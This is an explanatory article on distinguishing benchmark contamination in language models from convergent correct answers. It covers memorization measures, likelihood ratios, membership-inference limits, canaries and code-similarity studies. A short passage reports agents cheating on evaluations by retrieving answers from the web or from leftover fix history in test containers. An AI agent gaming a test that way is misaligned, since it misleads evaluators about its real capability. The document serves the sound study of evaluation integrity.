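# Telling benchmark contamination apart from independently reached correct answers

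## Contamination and independent convergence on one answer

Benchmark contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a language model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare models. Each problem usually comes with a reference answer, which is a fact, number, program or proof that the benchmark's makers accept as correct. Training data is the text from which a model learns to predict the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). For example, *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained on 15 trillion tokens, around seven terabytes of text.

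Much of that text comes from the public web, where many benchmarks are also published, so a model may match a reference answer because it saw that answer in training. It may also match because the problem has few, if any, other correct answers, so a competent solver who has never seen the reference would write the same thing. This is called a convergent answer. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. An examiner who sees only the marks cannot tell which student had the key.

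Definitions of contamination differ. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, limits it to the inadvertent inclusion of test samples in the pre-training corpus, the text used in the first and largest stage of training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and derivative discussions, which can arrive through blog posts, teaching materials or the question-and-answer sets of later training stages. The broader definition is safer because training on paraphrases can also inflate scores. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which rephrased test items lifted a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of the much larger GPT-4 and evaded filters that search for shared runs of words.

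### Exposure, memorization and the effect on the score

Someone who calls a result contaminated may mean that the item was in the training data (exposure), that the model stored information about it (memorization), or that this raised the score, and each claim needs separate evidence.

Models often retain little of the text they are trained on. Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure, which comes from smaller models, holds at 8 billion parameters, the model can store about 3.6 gigabytes. That is roughly one two-thousandth of its seven terabytes of training text, too little to keep most passages word for word. They define memorization as information about a particular training text beyond what general predictability explains. They argue that a model's output alone does not prove memorization, because a suitable prompt can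 make a model produce almost any string, and a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before.

In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) separated memorization from score gains by experiment. They trained BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in masked words, on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled test items, and held back a comparable set of items. They measured memorization as how much better the model filled in labels for the included items than for the held-back ones. They measured the effect on the score, which they called exploitation, as the gap between the two sets after further training on the task itself. With 600 million tokens of Wikipedia text and 100 copies of a sentiment test, memorization reached 15 percentage points and exploitation less than 1. When the test items came early in training, however, exploitation reached as much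 as 17 points and exceeded measured memorization, so the memorization measure did not capture all the information that the model later used.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, isolated the effect of exposure to answers on current models' scores. Singh built 2,048 families of small programming tasks, each with four candidate values, only one of which made the program behave correctly. The correct value was given only in a private record. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters (small add-on modules), each on the records for one half of the families, and tested both on every family. Accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing on families whose records the adapter had not seen, and 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher on those whose records it had. Even the best result after exposure was below 36%, although training repeated each record 32 times. The size of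 the gain depends on the adapter settings, so it cannot be used to correct other models' scores. The design separates exposure from capability because no solver could have derived the answers, which is not true of real benchmarks. Singh notes that on real benchmarks, even a verbatim response does not show whether it came from general capability or from prior access.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared the scores of 47 public models on original and paraphrased items and found that contamination raised absolute scores fairly uniformly and seldom changed the ranking.

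### Four routes to a matching answer

A model can reach the reference answer by recalling the test item, by drawing on ordinary knowledge from other sources, by deriving the answer, or by looking it up during the test. The value of 2^100, an example from Morris and colleagues, can be reached in all four ways, each giving the same 31 digits. The training data may have contained the benchmark's own question and answer, or an unrelated table of powers of two. A model could also double 1 a hundred times, and an agent (a model that can operate tools such as a web browser) could find the number on a web page.

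Whether a model can legitimately answer from ordinary knowledge depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Angulo and colleagues hold that prior access becomes contamination only when it lets a system reach the score without using the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. They describe a private clinical genomics test with questions written from published case reports. No question leaked, but a model that had learned the reports could retrieve the associations without the intended reasoning. They make the same point about a model asked to predict a gene's discovery when its training data postdates that discovery. A quiz on published facts, by contrast, tests whether the model has learned those facts elsewhere.

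There is no sharp line between recall and derivation when texts follow a template. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), a study of memorization in language models, distinguishes rare sequences, which a model has to store, from sequences it can rebuild because they begin predictably and follow a common pattern. A model trained on thousands of sorting functions may complete another one token for token without having stored any particular copy.

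Unlike the other routes, looking an answer up usually leaves a trace in the run's log. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that leaks from the web inflated agents' scores on six medical benchmarks by up to 4%. On one of them, MedMCQA, their main agent answered 97.5% of questions correctly when its searches retrieved the answer, and 84.4% when they led only to pages associated with the benchmark. Comparing these figures assumes that the two groups of questions were equally hard.

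In programming tests, the test environment may contain the answer. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes containers whose version history still held the human-written fixes. After the evaluators removed that history, none of eight models scored higher and one lost 8.0 percentage points. Hamin and Edelman use the term "solution contamination" for successful look-ups of newer code. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, they report finding such look-ups in at least 0.1% of their logs for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs.

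### Surprise and entropy

Recall, ordinary knowledge and derivation leave no such log, and the main clue is how predictable the answer was to begin with. Information theory measures this as surprise. An outcome of probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits: 1 bit for a probability of one half, 10 bits for one in 1,024. Entropy is the average surprise over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

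H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose that many programmers independently write a function that returns the larger of two numbers and that, ignoring differences in names, 70% use an if and an else, 20% a one-line conditional expression, and 10% a call to a library routine. The surprises of these forms are 0.515, 2.322 and 3.322 bits, and the entropy is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 1.16 bits. The if-and-else form is the canonical answer, the one that most competent solvers give. If the benchmark's reference has that form, a solver with no exposure to it has a 70% chance of matching it. Matching a reference in the library form would be somewhat stronger evidence of contamination, since only 10% of unexposed solvers would do so. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the surprise of the particular answer as well as the entropy of the task.

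Suppose the reference also contains an arbitrary twelve-word comment. If the author had 64 equally likely choices for each word, the comment carries 12 × 6 = 72 bits of information, and a second author would write the same comment by chance about once in 5 × 10²¹ attempts. Even with only four choices per word, the odds are about one in 17 million. A model that reproduces the comment almost certainly got it from a common source, though that source could be another page that quotes the code without mentioning the benchmark.

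Morris and colleagues measure memorization by comparing the tested model with a reference model, which stands in for general predictability. They count how many bits less surprising the text is with both models available than with the reference model alone. If the tested model gives the text the higher probability, the result is log₂(p_tested / p_reference); otherwise it is zero. Because no probability exceeds 1, the result can't exceed the surprise of the text under the reference model. If the reference model's probabilities match the shares in the example, the maximum is 72 bits for the comment but only about half a bit for the if-and-else function, even when the tested model has stored the benchmark's copy in full. How far a match should shift belief in exposure depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the match with exposure divided by its probability without.

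### Which parts of an answer are free to vary

In a low-entropy domain, the correct outputs for a task mostly take one of a few forms. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a loop that adds up the elements of an array. The first few tokens largely determine the rest, so people and machines complete it in similar or identical ways. The paper is about watermarking, in which a developer biases a model's choice of tokens in order to recognise its output later. This works only where the model has more than one plausible token to choose from. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) states more generally that an output must have some entropy to carry a robust, undetectable mark.

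Code is predictable partly because its grammar is strict. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) found that Java's entropy is 3 to 4 bits lower than English's under models that predict each token from the few before it, which makes Java 8 to 16 times more predictable. In *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018) corrected for syntax in several ways and still found Java more repetitive than English. They infer that programmers also choose to write in familiar patterns. However, a full match becomes less likely as code gets longer, because each token adds entropy. At an average of one bit per token, 5 tokens carry 5 bits and 200 tokens carry 200. Independently written solutions are therefore likely to match in full only if they are short or the task constrains them very tightly.

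Programmers have much more freedom in choosing names than in choosing keywords and operators. *How Developers Choose Names* (Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2021) reports that names make up about a third of the tokens in large open-source projects, and that the median chance of two developers picking the same name in its experiments was only 6.9%. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (Alpern, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that the chance is low and attributed the variety to disagreement over which concepts a name should include and how to express them. Programmers have even more freedom with comments, which don't affect what the program does, and they can put statements that don't depend on one another in any order.

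Short proofs have low entropy when the hypotheses permit only one natural argument, but the wording, the order of steps and the division into lemmas can still vary. In *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, Nikolaou (2026) wrote Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes in two ways for a proof checker, once directly and once as a lemma with a corollary. The texts were 74 and 94 units long, but mechanical simplification reduced both to the same proof. Other theorems can be proved by different arguments. Nikolaou mentions a catalogue of more than two hundred proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem of number theory.

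Short factual answers have the least room to vary. A question about a year has one correct answer, and a choice among four options carries at most 2 bits, even for someone who guesses. Correct answers can differ only in the phrasing around the fact, which a one-word answer doesn't have.

### The rangeCheck function

The same difficulty arises with code written by people. *Oracle v. Google*, a lawsuit over Java code in Google's Android platform, dealt in part with rangeCheck, a nine-line function that checks the range of a list of values before a program sorts it. The programmer Joshua Bloch wrote it at Sun Microsystems, which developed Java and was later bought by Oracle. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Copyrightability of Certain Replicated Elements* (2012), Bloch moved to Google in 2004, included the same function in sorting files he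 wrote in his spare time around 2007, and contributed those files to Android in 2009. Oracle had compared all fifteen million lines of Android with its own code and found little else that Google had copied, apart from lines that Java's rules require.

The jury found that rangeCheck infringed Oracle's copyright, and the judge, William Alsup, let that verdict stand, according to the appeals court in *Oracle v. Google* (2014). But Alsup, who writes code, thought the function was trivial. OSnews' *Alsup* quotes him telling Oracle's lawyer that he had written such blocks of code a hundred times: "I could do it, you could do it."

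His remark is about code *like* rangeCheck, which is a weaker claim than saying that another programmer would write the same nine lines. The order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gives the example of the opening line of a Java function that returns the larger of two numbers. Java's syntax fixes almost all of that line, but the programmer can name the two inputs x and y, or a and b, or arg1 and arg2. Matching names in rangeCheck would therefore be some evidence of copying, though Java programmers share naming habits and nine lines of routine checks offer few such choices. The text alone could not show where the function came from, but the court also knew who had written both versions and where he had worked in between. For a language model, the corresponding record is the training data, which Singh notes is often incomplete or inaccessible for the models that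 matter most.

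## How much a match proves and what a wrong verdict costs

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model saw an item, given that its output matches the reference. The arithmetic is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20%, for instance, corresponds to odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. In this form the rule is:

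posterior odds = prior odds × P(match | seen) / P(match | not seen)

The prior and posterior odds describe how likely exposure is before and after anyone looks at the output. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o / (1 + o).

Suppose an evaluator puts the prior probability of exposure at 20%, and the model then gives the canonical answer to a short coding problem. If a model that had seen the problem would give this answer with probability 0.95, and one that hadn't would give it with probability 0.7, the likelihood ratio is about 1.36. The odds of exposure rise from 0.25 to 0.34, and the probability rises only from 20% to about 25%. A different answer would have been more informative, because its likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.3, or one sixth, would have lowered the probability to 4%.

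When the reference code contains an arbitrary comment, a match is much more informative than a non-match. Suppose an exposed model reproduces the comment with probability 0.3 and an unexposed one with probability 0.0001. The likelihood ratio is 3,000, so a match raises the odds of exposure from 0.25 to 750, or the probability from 20% to over 99.8%. If the comment doesn't appear, the probability falls only to 15%, because most exposed models would also have left it out.

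The denominator of the likelihood ratio has to include every way a model could produce a match without having seen the benchmark item. If another web page quotes the same code, a model that never saw the benchmark might still produce the comment with probability 0.01. The likelihood ratio is then 30, and the posterior probability is 88%.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured both probabilities for Wikipedia passages. The study gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued word for word. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of passages from its training data and about 1.84% of comparable passages from after its training cutoff. That likelihood ratio of about 4 raises a 20% prior to 51%. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, a ratio of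 about 18, which raises the same prior to 82%. The true value of this second ratio is probably higher, because the only later passage the model reproduced contained text from its training data.

The prior matters as much as the likelihood ratio, so an evaluator who reports a flag should also state the prior. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) inserted documents into the training of a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, and measured how much more probable each document became. They set a threshold that only 1% of unseen documents exceeded. Of the documents included once in training, 3.8% exceeded it, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of 3.8. If half of all candidates were in the training data, 79% of flags are correct. If 5% were, 17% of flags are correct, and if 0.2% were, less than 1% are.

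### Many items and shared causes

A benchmark audit tests many items, so false positives add up. With a false-positive rate of 1%, an audit of 500 clean items produces five false flags on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is above 99%. Suppose the benchmark also contains 50 contaminated items, and the audit flags 3.8% of them. That adds about two correct flags, so about five in seven flags are wrong.

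Statisticians deal with this by limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong flags among all flags. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) uses this approach to select sets of training items. Banaei and colleagues tried it with a limit of 5%, and their basic score identified no documents, even when half of the candidates were in the training data. A refined score that allows for noise within each document identified 54 of 4,832 seen documents and wrongly flagged three unseen ones. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, point to two further difficulties: the distribution of scores for unseen data is usually unknown, and the estimates for different records depend on one another.

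Dependence also limits how far an evaluator can add up weak evidence. Ten canonical matches, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.36, would together have a ratio of about 21 if they were independent, and would move a 20% prior to 84%. But the matches may have one cause. If the benchmark's author and the model both follow the same style guide, a model that matches one answer will probably match the other nine. The correct calculation multiplies conditional probabilities:

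P(match 1 and match 2 | not seen) = P(match 1 | not seen) × P(match 2 | match 1, not seen)

If the first match makes the other nine certain, whether or not the model saw the items, the likelihood ratio for all ten is only 1.36, the same as for the first match alone.

Banaei and colleagues measured a shared cause of this kind. Most of the text they inserted came from scientific papers on the arXiv preprint server. After training, the model assigned about 4.3% more probability per token to arXiv papers it had never seen. Being in the training data added only about 2.3%. An auditor who compared arXiv papers with unrelated text would therefore mostly detect that the model had read similar papers, and testing more papers wouldn't remove the error. Comparing each paper with an unseen one from the same field largely removes it. Thirteen such pairs, drawn from all their sources, were enough to detect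 training on a collection four times out of five, at a 5% false-positive rate.

### Counterfactual memorization

P(match | not seen) refers to a model that usually doesn't exist: the same model trained without the item. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained such models on a small scale. They define the counterfactual memorization of a text x as a difference between two averages:

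mem(x) = performance on x of models trained with x − performance on x of models trained without x

For each of three text collections, the researchers trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. About 100 models had therefore seen any given document and 300 had not. Each document's score was the share of its tokens predicted correctly by models that had seen it, minus the share predicted correctly by models that had not. An announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, and a news report about a suspended student scored 0.28. An automated notice about stock options scored only 0.04, because the data contained many near-copies of it and models that had never seen it predicted it almost as well. Very difficult texts also scored low, since even the models trained on them couldn't predict them. A model may therefore have been trained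 on a text even if the text's score is low.

The definition allows other measures of performance, including the probability of a match. Exposure raises that probability by 0.95 − 0.7 = 0.25 for the canonical answer above and by about 0.30 for the comment, although their likelihood ratios are 1.36 and 3,000. These differences measure how much exposure changed the model's performance. How strongly a match points to exposure depends on the likelihood ratio, so contamination can raise a score substantially on items where no single match would reveal it. If the measure is the logarithm of the match probability, the difference equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

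### The prior-aware ratio

Retraining a large model for every item is too expensive. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a substitute that needs only the model under test and samples of its training text. They split a training text into a prefix p and a suffix s and compute:

P(s | p) / P(s)

The ratio divides P(s | p), the probability that the model continues prefix p with sequence s, by the average probability of s after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. A sequence counts as memorized only if both P(s | p) and the ratio exceed set thresholds. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", but that name is also a common placeholder elsewhere, so the denominator is relatively large and the ratio modest.

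Tiwari and colleagues tested the prior-aware ratio on small GPT-2 models trained on Wikipedia text. They chose 50 passages ending in names that ranged from very common to unique, and for each passage they retrained a model without it to compute the counterfactual memorization. This had a correlation of 0.71 with the logarithm of the ratio, so a linear relation accounts for about half of the variation. They call the experiment a proof of concept and recommend the ratio for ranking sequences, not as a calibrated replacement for counterfactual memorization.

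They then applied it to text from the training data of LLaMA and OPT, two families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. With the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods classified as memorized failed the new criterion, which suggests they were statistically common. The share was highest for short names of people, places and organisations. Around 40% of longer passages known to occur only once in the training data also failed. These percentages depend on the threshold, which Tiwari and colleagues set by averaging the ratio over stock sentences such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". This method doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate. All the sequences came from the training data, so the finding concerns why the models could reproduce them, not whether the models had been exposed to them.

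The prior-aware ratio has a more basic limit for benchmarks. It divides by the probability of the answer after an unrelated prompt, whereas the likelihood ratio divides by the probability that an unexposed model gives the answer after the same prompt. In the 2^100 example, a model that can do the multiplication might give the 31 digits with probability 0.9 after the question and 10⁻¹⁵ after a random piece of text. The prior-aware ratio is then 9 × 10¹⁴, even though the model derived the answer. If a model that had stored the answer would give it with probability 0.99, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1.

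The same happens whenever the prompt determines the answer, and benchmark questions are usually written so that it does. Tiwari and colleagues' list of high-scoring texts includes a passage from an algebra proof whose continuation relies on notation introduced a line earlier. The ratio is useful for discounting stock phrases, such as a standard licence notice at the top of a program, but it doesn't discount a solution that a capable model could derive.

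### The missing untrained model

A membership inference attack is a test that uses a model's behaviour on a text, usually how probable the model finds it, to judge whether the text was in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can know the false-positive rate of such a test on a commercial model. They define that rate as follows:

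false-positive rate = P(the test flags x, when the model comes from a training run without x)

The probability is taken over repeated training runs, with the text x held fixed. Estimating it would require retraining the model without x, perhaps many times. Outsiders don't know the full training data or procedure, and even if they did, retraining would be too expensive.

To estimate a test's false-positive rate, auditors run it on other texts that the model can't have seen and count the false flags. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that this averages over texts when it should average over models. Suppose a text x would happen to be very predictable to half of all models trained without it, but none of the comparison texts would be. The true false-positive rate for x is then 50%, while the estimate from the other texts is zero. This is the normal case for a canonical answer, because such an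 answer is predictable to any competent model, though Zhang, Das and colleagues present it as an unlucky accident of training. Comparison items with less constrained answers won't reveal these false positives.

The comparison texts may also differ from x in other ways. Texts published after the training cutoff mention new events and may differ in style, so a model can predict them less well for reasons unrelated to training. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the difference, but the published cutoff may be wrong, and the developer may have collected some sources long before it. Comparisons between models have a similar problem. Researchers often infer whether a model was exposed to a benchmark from whether it came out after the benchmark. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* describes a check on this practice,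 which estimates the effect of exposure with two different weightings of the items and treats the comparison as confounded if the two estimates have opposite signs.

An author could instead hold back alternative versions of a text and test whether the model assigns a higher probability to the published one. However, the model may do so because it trained on other texts that discuss the published version. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have written about Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the name is common on Wikipedia, in reviews and on fan sites. Benchmarks have the same problem when people discuss the published questions online and the held-back versions remain unknown.

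*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) reports audits in which standard tests failed to distinguish the presence of one exact record from exposure to a family of similar ones. It concludes that a positive score can't prove an individual copyright claim. The distinction matters less to an evaluator who counts paraphrases and discussions of an item as contamination, but it still matters if the similar text is legitimate source material, such as the textbook the question's author worked from.

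### Replies to the argument

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. One is a canary, a random string that the owner hides in the data before publication. If the owner draws it from N equally likely strings and the model ranks it among the k most probable of them, the false-positive rate is at most k / N, however the developer trained the model. For a nine-digit number ranked first, the rate is at most one in a billion. The bound holds only if the string doesn't influence other pages on the web. Benchmark makers can use the same idea by randomizing answer keys.

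Watermarks that the owner adds to the text before publication rest on similar reasoning. The third kind of evidence is the extraction of long passages. If each prompt has many about equally likely continuations, the false-positive rate is roughly at most the number of prompts tried divided by the number of continuations per prompt. That rate can be negligible for several sentences of a news article. The bound is useless when one continuation is by far the most likely, as "5 6 7 8" is after "1 2 3 4", or as a canonical answer is after its question.

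*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use random strings to check, after training, what data a model was trained on. Code repositories and forums already contain strings that a known procedure generates at random, such as cryptographic hashes and shortened web addresses. An auditor can generate new strings by the same procedure and test whether the model assigns higher probability to the real ones. The new strings come from exactly the same distribution as the real ones, and the method produced no false positives in tests on the open Pythia and OLMo models. It works only if the suspect data contains such strings. If a benchmark was built from public repositories, the model could also have learned the real hashes from the original repositories without seeing the benchmark.

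Cooper and colleagues answer the objection about comparison texts by redefining the error rate. Their conformal test, which sets its threshold from matched controls, limits how often the procedure flags unseen texts of a given kind. It doesn't give the probability that retrained models would fail on one particular text. This is adequate for estimating how common memorization is in a large collection, provided the controls are unseen and comparable, but it is weaker support for an accusation about a single item.

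The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 2 1B with its training recipe, data order and intermediate versions. Banaei and colleagues used these to repeat a 50-billion-token stage of the training, inserting one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. The institute's own run served as the missing model, trained without those documents. This let them measure the false-positive rate, but the test still found only 3.8% of documents seen once. A comparison model trained on the same data in another order was nearly as good, retaining 92% of the advantage over guessing. Researchers can therefore test the null hypothesis for an open model, though they usually cannot tell whether it saw a particular document once. The objection still applies to models whose data and recipe are secret.

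Popular benchmark items may appear in the training data many times. When Banaei and colleagues inserted arXiv papers eight times each, the test detected 79% of them at a 1% false-positive rate, though this estimate is based on only about 100 pairs. At those rates, if only 0.2% of candidates were in the training data, 13% of flags would be correct.

### When to flag an item

How much evidence is enough depends on what happens if the verdict is wrong. Let q be the posterior probability of contamination, F the cost of a false positive and M the cost of a miss, both relative to a correct verdict. Flagging the item has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F, and clearing it has an expected cost of q × M. Flagging is better when q × M is larger than (1 − q) × F, which gives the rule:

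flag when q / (1 − q) > F / M

The left side is the posterior odds, so the likelihood ratio has to exceed F / M divided by the prior odds. The table applies this to a prior of 20% and illustrative cost ratios.

| Decision | F / M | Posterior probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly accusing a developer | 100 | 99% | 400 |
| Discounting a high score on a dangerous capability | 10 | 91% | 40 |
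| Deleting one item from a large benchmark | 1/4 | 20% | 1 |
| Discounting a high score on a protective capability | 1/10 | 9% | 0.4 |

The match on the arbitrary comment, with a ratio of 3,000, meets the standard for accusing a developer at this prior. The match on the canonical answer falls far short. If the prior were 0.2%, an accusation would need a ratio of about 50,000, so the comment alone would no longer be enough.

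Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that claims of memorization need very low false-positive rates. According to Cooper, researchers generally consider calling something memorized when it isn't a much worse error than under-reporting. The usual minimum for a claim is a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reports that models with additional training could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Its researchers prompted the models with plot summaries, generated 100 outputs per excerpt and counted every run of five or more words that also appeared in the book. Cooper objects that such short runs can arise by coincidence or from words in the summary, and that pooling them doesn't fix this. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between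 20% and 51%, although no single output matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words.

Cooper doesn't deny that the models memorized text, and accepts the longest continuous matches as genuine. The missing step is to run the same procedure on books published after the models were trained, which would show how much coverage arises without memorization. Cooper made the criticism public because people preparing copyright lawsuits had asked about citing the paper. For benchmarks, the 50-token minimum means that a short answer can't by itself support an accusation of contamination, however many models reproduce it.

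**Deleting items.** Deleting one clean item by mistake does little harm. If five of 500 items are removed at random, the statistical uncertainty of the score grows by about 0.5%. This favors a low threshold for deletion, but at the one in the table, even the canonical answer, at 25%, leads to deletion. False flags then fall mainly on items with canonical answers, which competent models tend to get right. Suppose a clean benchmark has 100 such items, of which a model solves 95%, and 400 others, of which it solves half. Deleting the 100 items lowers the model's score from 59% to 50%, and the evaluator might mistake the drop for proof of contamination.

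An evaluator who compares several models on one benchmark has more reason to delete suspect items. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (2026) counts an item as contaminated if any of the tested models trained on it, and limits the expected share of such items among those kept. If each of five models had an independent 20% chance of having trained on any given item, about 67% of items would count as contaminated. Missing a contaminated item matters less if the evaluator only wants to rank the models, since contamination seldom changed the order in the comparison of 47 models described earlier.

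Suppose a developer tests whether a model can find exploitable flaws in software, and will add safeguards if the score is high. If the developer wrongly attributes a high score to contamination, it will underestimate the model and may release it without those safeguards. If it misses real contamination, it will take unnecessary precautions. If the first error is worse, the developer should demand strong evidence of contamination before discounting the score.

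Evidence of exposure doesn't prove that a correct answer depended on it, because the model might have solved the problem anyway. In the canonical example, an exposed model succeeds with probability 0.95 and an unexposed one with probability 0.7. If exposure never prevents a success, it accounts for (0.95 − 0.7) / 0.95, or 26%, of the exposed model's correct answers. If the probability of exposure is 25%, the chance that this answer depended on it is about 7%.

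Missing contamination becomes the worse error when people intend to rely on the capability. If the same developer wants a model to detect malicious code written by other models, an inflated score could lead it to deploy an unreliable monitor. Even weak evidence of contamination is then a good reason to discount the result and test again on new problems. A very low false-positive rate is a poor choice here because it leaves so much contamination undetected. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test in Banaei and colleagues' experiment missed 96% of documents the model had seen once. If a document had a 20% probability of exposure before that test, not being flagged would lower it only to 19.5%.

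A high false-positive rate is also reasonable when a flag only leads to a closer look. Zhang, Das and colleagues object to membership tests as proof but consider them sound as a first filter before a check that takes more work. The filter's exact error rate matters little as long as it leaves few enough candidates to examine.

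## How often independent solvers produce the same text

The denominator of the likelihood ratio is the coincidence rate, which is how often solvers who have not seen a text produce a match for it. Researchers have measured such rates for code and multiple-choice answers, but few made sure that the solvers had never seen the text they matched. Their definitions of a match also vary, from one identical line to a similar program.

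### Fragments of code

Gabel and Su, in *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code* (2010), asked how much of a program someone could assemble by pasting in pieces of existing programs. They collected about 6,000 open-source projects in C, C++ and Java, 420 million lines in all. For each project they computed the share of tokens that fall inside at least one run of a given length that also occurs elsewhere in the collection. They then repeated the count with every name replaced by a placeholder, so that two loops that differ only in their variable names would match. The medians for C projects were:

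| Length of run | Exact text | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 63.3% | 98.3% |
| 20 tokens | 7.8% | 59.5% |
| 35 tokens | 4.1% | 14.8% |
| 77 tokens | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 120 tokens | 1.4% | 2.7% |

Six tokens make up about one line. If names are ignored, almost every line of C already exists somewhere, while an exact match of three lines is fairly uncommon. The definition of a match matters as much as the length. When Gabel and Su let up to four of the 20 tokens differ, the median for exact text rose from 7.8% to 49.9%. An auditor who loosens the definition to catch disguised copies will therefore also find many more coincidental matches.

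The study did not rule out exposure, since programmers copy code from one another. Gabel and Su ignored files with the same content or the same name as a file in the project, but a function pasted into a differently named file still counted. They interpret the long exact matches as mostly deliberate copies. Replacing names produces extra matches at 10 to 40 tokens, which they interpret as mostly incidental. If the long matches are mostly copies, the coincidence rate at 120 tokens is well below 1.4%.

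These are also rates of matching *anything* in 420 million lines. A programmer working on something else is much less likely to match one particular reference solution, but one working on the same problem may be much more likely to match it.

### Programs written for the same task

Programming courses provide many solutions to the same problem. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (Dickey, 2025) cites an analysis by Hicks and colleagues of short exercises. For some problems with solutions of about ten lines, the plagiarism detector Moss flagged 93% of submissions as similar, although there was no evidence of cheating. Longer programs diverge, even when students discuss them. Dickey reviewed the code of about 100 students on 40 problems a semester for four years, and found that students who regularly worked out their solutions together still wrote very different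 code if they hadn't looked at each other's.

In *Managing Plagiarism in Programming Assignments with Blended Assessment and Randomisation* (2016), Bradley compared students' programs in four introductory Java assignments using JPlag, a detector that ignores names and comments and reports the share of tokens in matching runs. The average similarity between two students' programs was 41% in a laboratory exam with narrowly specified tasks, 34% in a second narrow test, 15% in a partly open assignment, and 7% when students wrote a program to play the board game Oware. Students had the least opportunity to copy in the laboratory exam, where similarity was highest, so the narrowness of the task probably mattered more than copying did.

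Bradley assumed that few students copied but could not check this. The students had taken the same course, which can make their code similar even without copying. In the laboratory exam, average similarity was 35% in the first of five sessions and about 42% in the later ones. Students in later sessions may have heard about the exam, though the second session began immediately after the first.

Some pairs of students who work independently will submit answers much more similar than these averages. A group of 140 students forms 9,730 pairs. If similarity follows a normal distribution with the exam's mean of 41.2% and standard deviation of 11 points, about 13 pairs will exceed 74% without any copying.

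### Rewritten repositories

A low similarity score between two versions of a program doesn't rule out that the writer of one was exposed to the other. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library, released a new version that a coding agent had rewritten, and changed its licence. When the original author objected, the maintainer replied that JPlag, a code-similarity tool, had found a similarity of at most 1.29% between the two versions. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) had three agents rewrite six open-source Python projects from the ground up, three times each, with the original code in the agent's workspace. Although exposure was certain, 42 of the 54 rewrites had a similarity below 25%, and six were below 5%.

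Moumoula and colleagues then looked for traces that remain after a rewrite. They measured how many of the original's external imports (the outside libraries a program loads) reappeared, and how much of its "fingerprint", which includes details such as distinctive strings, numbers and configuration values. The rewrites kept 54% of the imports and 48% of the fingerprint. Unrelated projects shared only 10% of the imports and 13% of the fingerprint, so both signals look like good evidence of exposure.

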